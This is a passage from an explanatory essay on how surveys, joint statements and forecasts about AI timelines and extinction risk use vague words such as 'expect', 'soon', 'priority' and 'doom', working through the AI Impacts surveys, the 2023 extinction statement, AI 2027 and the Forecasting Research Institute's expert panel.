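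The 3% is good evidence about which worry comes first to researchers' minds, but much weaker evidence about how probable they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but is sure that criminals will misuse AI could reasonably name misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues had a separate category for alignment and control, which drew another 4% and probably included some people who fear that AI will escape human control. In Grace's survey, 38% of researchers put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes. The same researcher could have given both answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

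O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that surveys like Grace's treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. A median published on its own does hide diversity, but the individual answers show it. In Grace's survey, they ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. A question about one top worry can't show that range, because everyone who fears fake news more than extinction will leave extinction out, however likely they think it is.

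### How many people "expect" a discovery

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The main finding of *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) is that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults "expect" AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

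These figures are shares of people. A hurried reader might conclude that Anthropic's staff see a 91% chance of such a discovery, but they could all have a lower number in mind. Suppose that people "expect" whatever they think more than 50% likely. The average probability among staff could then be as low as

0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 0% ≈ 46%

or as high as

0.91 × 100% + 0.09 × 50% ≈ 96%.

For US adults, the same calculation gives anything from about 20% to 70%. The ranges overlap, so the two shares alone don't prove that the average staff member thinks the discovery is more likely than the average American does, although that is by far the most natural reading.

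The gap of 52 percentage points between the shares may also exaggerate the gap between the groups' beliefs. Suppose people's probabilities in each group roughly follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. The share of people above 50% is then Φ((m − 50)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 10 points, shares of 91% and 39% correspond to averages of about 63% and 47%, only 16 points apart. If s is 25 points, the averages are about 84% and 43%, 41 points apart. The shares differ more than the averages because the cutoff lies between the averages, where a small change in belief turns many people's "no" into "yes".

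Other answers in the survey show that the groups really do differ. On average, employed US adults said AI could cover 28% of their own working time by 2030, and Anthropic's staff said 75%. These are amounts, so the gap can't come from differences in how people use "expect". Some of it may come from differences in their jobs, since AI can probably take over more of a programmer's work than a nurse's. Sacher and colleagues also found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs.

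### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other risks on that scale.

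The sentence is easy to overinterpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes leading AI labs and scientists as calling for a global priority on AI safety while "citing existential risks comparable to nuclear war". The signers put AI on the same list as nuclear war, but they did not compare the two risks' probabilities or say how probable either one was.

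The signers' own figures vary widely. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has given a P(doom) above 80%. The chief executives among the signers, such as Altman and Amodei, have mentioned roughly 10% to 25%. These forecasts don't all cover the same event or period, and signers who publish a number may be more worried than those who don't.

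The signers can still agree on a priority if their probabilities differ, as long as each of them thinks the risk is high enough to justify it. In the same way, two people who put the chance of rain at 30% and 90% may both take an umbrella. The Center for AI Safety presented the statement as a way to open up discussion and to make it widely known that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Neither purpose required the signers to share a probability.

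This also makes the statement different from the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, which was written to convey how likely an attack was. The 2023 statement is a claim about what the world should do, so Hinton and Hendrycks would have no reason to withdraw their signatures if they compared their probability estimates.

Someone who considers pandemics a global priority could have signed the statement even if they put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.1%, which is close to the typical sceptic's figure in Rosenberg's study. A 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the roughly seven million that countries have officially attributed to COVID-19.

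Surveys suggest that researchers can give AI safety research a higher priority without giving extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, while the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three. In 2023, 58% of respondents put that probability at 5% or more, so at least 12% wanted more safety research while giving extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Some of them may have had other dangers in mind, because the question about priority covered research on any risk from AI.

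Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The agreement breaks down when a policy becomes expensive. Suppose a treaty to halt AI development would halve the risk of extinction, and that two signers both consider its costs as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. By the expected-loss rule, the treaty is worth signing only if

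p × 0.5 > 5%,

that is, if the risk p is above 10%. A signer who puts the risk at 1% should oppose the treaty, and one who puts it at 50% should support it. A research programme that removed a tenth of the risk, at a cost as bad as a 0.01% chance of extinction, would be worthwhile to anyone above 0.1%, so both of them should support that.

In Grace's survey, 70% of researchers wanted to give safety research a higher priority, but researchers disagreed about what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent preferred slower progress, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. Different estimates of the risk could explain this split, but so could expecting faster progress to cure diseases or doubting that a slowdown would reduce the risk. A politician can reasonably cite the 2023 statement in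 support of more safety research, but citing it in support of a halt assumes views that many signers may not hold.

"Priority" also doesn't specify how much should be done. One signer might have had in mind a few hundred million dollars a year for research, and another a new international agency with the power to shut down data centres. Like the two prime ministers in Koch's example who agree on "a strong signal", they would discover their disagreement only when somebody proposed a budget.

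### A standard scale for AI safety

One proposed remedy is for AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's probability terms, particularly in position papers and other writing for the public. Supporters compare AI safety with climate science. Both subjects are controversial, and many people who reject the experts' warnings are probably confused in good faith about what the experts mean. Climate scientists have used defined terms since the 1990s and have refined them under heavy criticism, so AI safety researchers would gain little by inventing their own. Supporters accept that numbers are often better, and would use the terms where words read more naturally.

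One objection to the IPCC scale is that it has no separate terms for risks below 1%. Supporters can reply that writers should give numbers for such small risks. That is sensible, but it means accepting that the scale doesn't work for many of the forecasts people argue about most.

People also disagree about which scale to adopt. British officials already use the PHIA yardstick, so anyone who writes for them might do better to follow it. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so two survey respondents with the same belief could give different answers. Someone who put an event at 3% could correctly tick "unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely" (0–10%) or "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges that Grace and colleagues printed are better suited to surveys.

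A simpler version of the proposal would have writers put a number in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)". This format needs no common list, and it worked best in the experiments on intelligence reports.

A scale like the IPCC's, which assigns probability ranges to words, would fix only some of the wording problems in AI surveys and statements. It could have defined "unlikely" for AAAI's respondents, but it would not have helped with "plausible", "concern", "expect" or "priority", because none of these is on the IPCC's list and some don't describe a probability. A scale might also make joint statements harder to write. Nearly everyone could sign a sentence that called extinction from AI "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, since that allows any probability up to 33%. But "very unlikely" would exclude anyone whose estimate was above 10%, so organisers who wanted many signatures would have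 a reason to avoid it.

The IPCC's scale would be more useful in a developer's risk report, where the company is responsible for its own wording and doesn't need hundreds of people to agree to it. A company that used the scale to call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" would commit to a probability of at most 1%, whereas calling the risk "very low" wouldn't commit it to any number.

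## "Soon" and other statements about when

The official scales give numbers for "likely" but not for "soon", "imminent" or "in the near future". Psychologists and linguists have studied time words far less than probability words, and much of what they know is about words for the past, such as "recently".

### How long "soon" lasts

Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, studied words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". In two experiments, people read sentences about everyday acts and estimated in numbers the time between the act and the moment of speaking. They gave larger estimates for acts that people do rarely and for acts that last a long time. "Just" can therefore mean some weeks ago in "John has just married", but not in "John has just smoked a cigarette".

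Almost forty years later, Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, found virtually no other experiments on vague time words. They told native English speakers how long ago an event happened, then asked how well a statement such as "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. A hundred people rated each of five events, from brushing teeth to getting married. For any one word, the ratings followed a similar curve for every event, but over very different lengths of time.

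Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, put this into a formula, which they fitted to ratings of six events:

fit = exp(−½ × ((Φ(t/σ) − μ)/s)²).

Here t is the time since the event and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The event determines σ, which is about 16 hours for brushing teeth and 4.4 years for marriage. The word determines μ and s, which for "recently" are 0.45 and 0.09 for every event. With these values, the fit of "recently" falls to one half after roughly two hours for brushing teeth, a month for a birthday and seven or eight months for a marriage.

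The length of time that "soon" suggests may depend on the kind of event a reader has in mind. A reader who thinks of human-level AI as a product launch might take "soon" to mean within months, while one who compares it to the industrial revolution might allow decades. No experiment seems to have tested this. The arrival of human-level AI also has no usual frequency or duration that readers could use to work out the time span.

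Data on what people mean by "soon" are scarce, even for ordinary events. *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that little is known about how people convert such expressions into numbers. It uses the usual method from research on probability words to collect estimates for 84 Chinese expressions, but from only about 50 people, most of them young. There seems to be no English dataset for "soon", let alone "imminent", comparable to Kucharski's collection. The closest may be the CIA survey's item on "next few years".

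Listeners can learn how a particular speaker uses a time word. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, showed people a man queuing at an airport beside a sign with the waiting time. People came to expect whichever phrase they had repeatedly heard him use for a 30-minute wait, "a bit" or "a while". But they could check his words against the sign ten times or more, whereas a forecaster's "soon" can be checked against the arrival of human-level AI only once.

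Distant dates may also be hard to picture. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad surveyed 572 people from 24 countries for *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006). The word "future" made respondents think of a point 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. A forecaster who calls 2045 "soon" because it falls within the lives of today's children may be talking about a time that many listeners can't imagine.

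Giving a period in years helps, but people can misread that too. *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues) describes earlier research in which people who saw a ten-year forecast thought the event was less likely to happen today than in year ten. The paper also found the same tendency for forecasts of under a week, among both scientists and non-scientists. Someone who reads Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% risk "within the next decade" might similarly picture a danger in 2036, although the forecast also covers 2027.

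### Why a date needs a probability

Nobody knows when AI will reach a given milestone, so a full forecast needs a probability for each possible year. Suppose that at the end of 2026, Erin forecasts when AGI will arrive. She gives 6% to 2027, 9% to 2028, 8% to 2029 and 7% to 2030. After that her yearly figures shrink, because she thinks that if current methods don't work within a few years, finding better ones could take a long time. Her running total reaches 50% in 2036, 80% in 2056 and 90% in 2076. The remaining 10% covers later years and the chance that AGI never arrives.

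Erin's most probable year for AGI (her mode) is 2028, but she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 (her median) and a 90% chance by 2076. She can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while giving it only a 9% chance. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because an invention cannot arrive before today, but obstacles can delay it for a long time.

Erin uses "AI by 2030" to mean a 30% chance. Another speaker might use it to mean a 90% chance, so the phrase is incomplete without a probability.

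A median alone can also make forecasters appear to agree when they don't. Suppose Frank thinks AGI has to wait for a technology due in the mid-2030s, and gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2040. His median is the same as Erin's, so a survey that published only medians would show them agreeing. Yet Erin thinks AGI by 2030 is fifteen times as likely as Frank does, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to prepare for first.

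Forecasters disagree with one another and are also individually unsure, and a single median shows neither. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts. Across all their questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

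### The year in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake human experts within a few years. Several newspapers treated the year in the title as a confident prediction. About nine months later, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that the group had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It said newspapers had confused the group's old mode (the single most likely year) with its newer medians (the years by which it thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving).

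The post also lists the medians for AGI that two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, held over the years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast had been 2027 until two months earlier, but Lifland's had never been 2027.

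The confusion peaked when the group released a new forecasting model in December 2025. AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with a date that the new model produced from median settings. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, but the newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. They therefore mistook a difference between two forecasters' statistics for a change in Kokotajlo's view.

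Measuring a delay from the year in a forecast's title can greatly exaggerate it. If a year such as "2028" stands for the middle of that year, as the group assumed in its graph, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication and Lifland's by three and a half. Someone who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median would have found a delay of seven and a half years.

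The group accepts part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Using a single year as the title also made the mistake likely. One reader suggested a standard list of "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent's old phrase, but such a list wouldn't have helped, because it does not distinguish a mode from a median.

Even Eli Lifland and his coauthors on *AI 2027* don't always distinguish the median from the mode. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said that they had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and added that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". He also said that many of the scenario's details were improbable individually. For example, they had to pick specific goals for the AI systems, and he recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even the most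 likely scenario can therefore be very unlikely as a whole. If a scenario contained five such details, each independent and 20% likely, the chance of all five coming true would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That is a modest delay for readers who took 2027 as the most probable year, but a clear failure for those who took it as a promise.

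The update's new dates are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If the authors see some chance that a treaty or a funding collapse will slow it, their unconditional dates must be later.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Two researchers can give different dates just because they were asked in different ways. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. The fixed-probability format asked for the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the fixed-year format asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probability answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-year answers.

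Because chance decided who got which format, differences between the people can hardly explain a gap that large. Had the researchers used only one format, they would have reported either 2040 or 2057. Their published date of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap is also larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. (An even larger gap, of about 70 years, separates HLMI from the full automation of labour.)

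The figures of 17 and 34 come from averaging curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers instead, and the same doubling appears there.

| Format | Median answers about HLMI |
|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed year | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

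The typical respondent placed both a 10% and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) twice as far in the future in the fixed-year format as in the fixed-probability format. Grace and colleagues also found later dates from the fixed-year format across their other milestones, as they had in 2016 and 2022.

One possible cause is that the fixed-probability question assumes HLMI will arrive. A researcher who thinks there is only a 40% chance that it ever will cannot truthfully name a year for 50%. Some respondents in this position may have entered a very large number, since the average answer for 50% was 1,310 years, although the median was 20. Others may have named an ordinary date anyway. On the fixed-year question, a doubter can give a low probability for every year.

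*Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) suggests that experts may be reluctant to say an event will certainly occur, yet content to estimate how many years it will take. Such caution would lower the probabilities they give in the fixed-year format and so make the implied dates later. The years in the question could also affect the answers, since someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it.

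Donovan and her colleagues show that such judgements can be inconsistent even among people who forecast as part of their job. They asked scientists at volcano observatories to estimate the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years, and the number of years within which an eruption was at least 50% likely. For example, an eruption can't have a 10% chance of happening within 30 years and a 50% chance of happening within 20. Of the 70 respondents in this analysis, 71% contradicted themselves, either between the two question formats or within one.

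There is no good reason to trust either format alone. The fixed-year format allows for the possibility that HLMI never arrives, and it gives governments the figure they usually want, such as the probability of HLMI before 2035. But the results depend on which years the surveyors list, which they could test by giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead. A better check is to ask the same person both questions, point out any contradiction, and let them decide which answer to change. If a respondent has been asked in only one format, an answer of 2040 may reflect the format nearly as much as their beliefs.

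### From early 2027 to 2050

Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is the earliest of the forecasts discussed here. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company never made its probability clear. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, but others read differently. The post expects the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, though not because it expects slow progress. It predicts that by early 2027 AI systems will succeed more often than not at research engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day.

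The expert panel's views were much further from the companies'. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of "imminent" superintelligence. The panel's organisers asked its members directly about AGI in April and May 2026, and published the results that June in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

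| Forecaster | Date for AGI | What the date means |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2027 | "We expect", with no clear probability |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | December 2030 | Median |
| Lifland, January 2026 | January 2035 | Median |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | Median, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | Median, if AGI comes before 2100 |

These forecasters did not all define AGI the same way. For the panel, it meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it was built.

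The condition in the last column also affects the dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming that it did, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the condition and gives about 20%, 40% and 60% for the same years. The chance then reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the date in the headline. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. The institute's heading includes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the assumption that AGI comes this century.

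The panel may be underestimating the speed of AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months to go, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is some reason to think the panel's later dates should be earlier, but not a strong one, since fast progress in software might not carry over to every other desk job.

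Some researchers are far more sceptical than the panel's median. In the AI Impacts survey, at least 15% of those who answered the fixed-year question gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years (by 2063). Other sceptical statements, such as the AAAI survey result, have no date.

Despite these differences, many of these people could accept the same sentence. The AI Futures Project holds that AGI "might be built soon" and that the world should prepare for it. The median panel expert, who gives AGI a roughly 20% chance of being built by 2039, could agree. But Kokotajlo thought AGI would more likely than not be built within five years, whereas the median expert would say the same only for a span of about thirty years.

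Adamczewski recommends describing such forecasts by two points on the distribution instead of one year. After combining the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 but will "probably" (80%) be feasible by 2103. This shows how uncertain the typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree. The middle half of them gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also offers a shorter version, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That period does have a 60% chance, but the shorter version omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which matters most to anyone worried about AI arriving "soon".

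## Differences over what event is being forecast

Adamczewski places "full automation" between 2048 and 2103, but the term combines two events. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every job. The forecast dates were 69 years apart, even though the two events look almost identical.

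Forecasts can also give the same date for different events. The survey's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI among superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also 2047. But HLMI requires machines to do all work, including physical work such as plumbing, more cheaply than people. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost up to five times as much as a person. Someone who expects this AGI in 2047 would probably expect HLMI later.

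### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They defined full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point at which unaided machines can do the same for every occupation. In both cases, they told respondents to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

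| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The dates are far apart and in the wrong order. If a job is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising for this reason and don't know what causes it. Respondents had no chance to notice the inconsistency because the two questions went to different random groups.

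The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so it doesn't come from the way the researchers combined them. The median chance within 20 years was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, and the median number of years until a 50% chance was 70 for FAOL and 20 for HLMI.

The two blocks of questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI block told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Some of the people who answered about occupations may therefore have allowed for a war or a collapse that stops AI research. But this would explain the gap only if they thought such a disruption very likely. Around 2050, the survey's combined forecasts give HLMI a chance of about 50% and FAOL a chance of about 20%. If a disruption with probability d were the only difference, then

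0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.2,

so d would have to be 60%. Few researchers can have thought it that likely that science would break down by the middle of the century.

The FAOL block also began with questions about particular jobs. Respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then did the same for a job they thought would be among the last to go. They forecast the automation of all jobs only after answering these questions. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" without this preparation may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones. If so, the gap is a framing effect, and the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

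Alternatively, the respondents may have thought of a job as more than its tasks. A hospital manager writes reports, chairs meetings and reads budgets, but also decides which of these needs doing today and is responsible for the result. A researcher could believe that machines will be able to do each task long before they can do the whole job. The definition of HLMI says "every task", which arguably includes deciding what to do next, but respondents may not have read it so strictly. Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute considers it reasonable to dispute that automating every task is equivalent to automating every job.

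The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the wording, the assumption about science and the preparatory questions all changed together. Researchers could test the effect of the preparatory questions by asking some people to name the hardest task before they forecast HLMI. If their forecasts moved most of the way to 2116, the preparation would be the main cause of the gap.

Even within the FAOL group, respondents may have had different events in mind. Adamczewski found that their implied probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers did not split this way. Some respondents may have read "all occupations" literally and thought of a job that would resist automation for centuries, while others pictured an economy that no longer needs workers. Or they may simply have disagreed about AI. Either way, 2116 falls between the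 two groups and matches few respondents' beliefs.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This is a small sample, but it suggests that many people have read that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2047 without learning that a differently worded question produced a date of 2116.

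Adamczewski treated the questions as two versions of one question and pooled the answers, which gave a median of 2073. A single figure prevents people from picking whichever date suits them. But if tasks and jobs are different, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski points out that Grace and colleagues already pool answers from the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats, even though those answers also differ widely. That pooling is easier to defend, because both formats define the event the same way.

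All these dates reflect what researchers believed in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 called the results "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has given newer forecasts of AGI, but the event they forecast is not entirely clear. The main text of the institute's post sets the standard for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets it at outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the first standard years before the second.

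### Extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes

Grace and colleagues also asked about disaster in four ways. They asked everyone to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then gave each person one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

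| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

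The meaning of the last column depends on whether it includes answers of exactly 10%. The paper's abstract has "at least" 10%, but a later passage has "greater than" 10%. Many people answer with round numbers, so excluding answers of exactly 10% could make the share much smaller. For the question about control, "at least" must be right, because the median would have been above 10% if 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%.

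Human inability to control AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. A small difference in answers could produce this gap, because so many people answered 5% or 10% that the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the broader question and 51% for the narrower one, and a 4-point difference between groups of this size could be due to chance. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, though, so naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine and raise some people's estimates.

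The question about "extremely bad" outcomes had the smallest share of answers of at least 10%. It might have been expected to produce the highest numbers, since it covers any extremely bad result and assumes that HLMI exists. Perhaps having to make the probabilities of five outcomes add up to 100% reminded people to assign some probability to the good ones.

Critics have complained that few people answered the extinction questions, because only about a quarter of respondents saw the version with a 100-year limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. It also argues that the answers support one another, since a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance overall. That implication holds for probabilities, but the answers about control show that groups of respondents don't always follow such logic. The conclusion that the typical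 researcher gave at least 5% doesn't depend on this argument, because it holds for each of the four questions separately.

Another objection is that the wording combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. AI Impacts accepts this, but it chose the broader wording to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments, and AI Impacts thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. It therefore warns that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

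A respondent who answered 5% might have meant a 4.9% chance of disempowerment and a 0.1% chance of extinction, or the reverse. The first split implies about eight million expected deaths from extinction, and the second about 390 million. Respondents may also have pictured disempowerment differently. The word "similarly" suggests something about as bad as extinction, such as permanent enslavement, but a hurried reader might include a comfortable world in which machines make the important decisions.

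Narrower questions tend to get lower answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100, and superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. The tournament and the survey had different participants, so the narrower event may explain only part of the difference in their results.

### What "doom" and "existential catastrophe" include

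"Existential catastrophe" can cover even more outcomes than "doom". Philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future generally use the term for any event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Extinction is the obvious example, but a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if the population kept growing.

Suppose that Gita gives these probabilities for the next hundred years, and that at most one of the outcomes can happen:

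| Outcome | Gita's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2% |
| AI takes control for good and people survive without power | 8% |
| AI causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers | 3% |
| A small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else forever | 7% |

Gita's P(doom) is 2% if "doom" means extinction, 10% if it also includes AI takeover, and 13% if it includes collapse as well. Under the philosophers' definition of existential catastrophe, it is 20%. Her friend Hugo, who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, could compare numbers with her and conclude that they agree. But Gita might want strict limits on what governments may do with AI, while Hugo might want governments to take control of it to prevent an accident.

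A death toll makes it clearer which event is being forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. They also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| AI-caused event by 2050 | Median expert |
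|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 5% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 1% |

A newspaper could call any of these events an "AI disaster", and could therefore report that experts think one probable or very unlikely.

The 10% death threshold does not match "doom" either. It includes a plague that kills a billion people, from which humanity could recover, and excludes a bloodless takeover by AI, which many people would call doom. So the expert panel and the AI Impacts survey both had a median forecast of 10%, but for different events. The panel's experts were forecasting a catastrophe above this threshold by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The survey question covered extinction and disempowerment through loss of control, with no death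 toll, deadline or assumption about the speed of progress.

### The 23% chance of "rapid" progress

In 2025 the institute's panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can plan a family holiday and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

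The panellists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made, not how probable each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard compared the forecasts to those for an election, where a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

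The blogger titotal then worked out how far the numbers could differ. Imagine an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" as its most common answer. If it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

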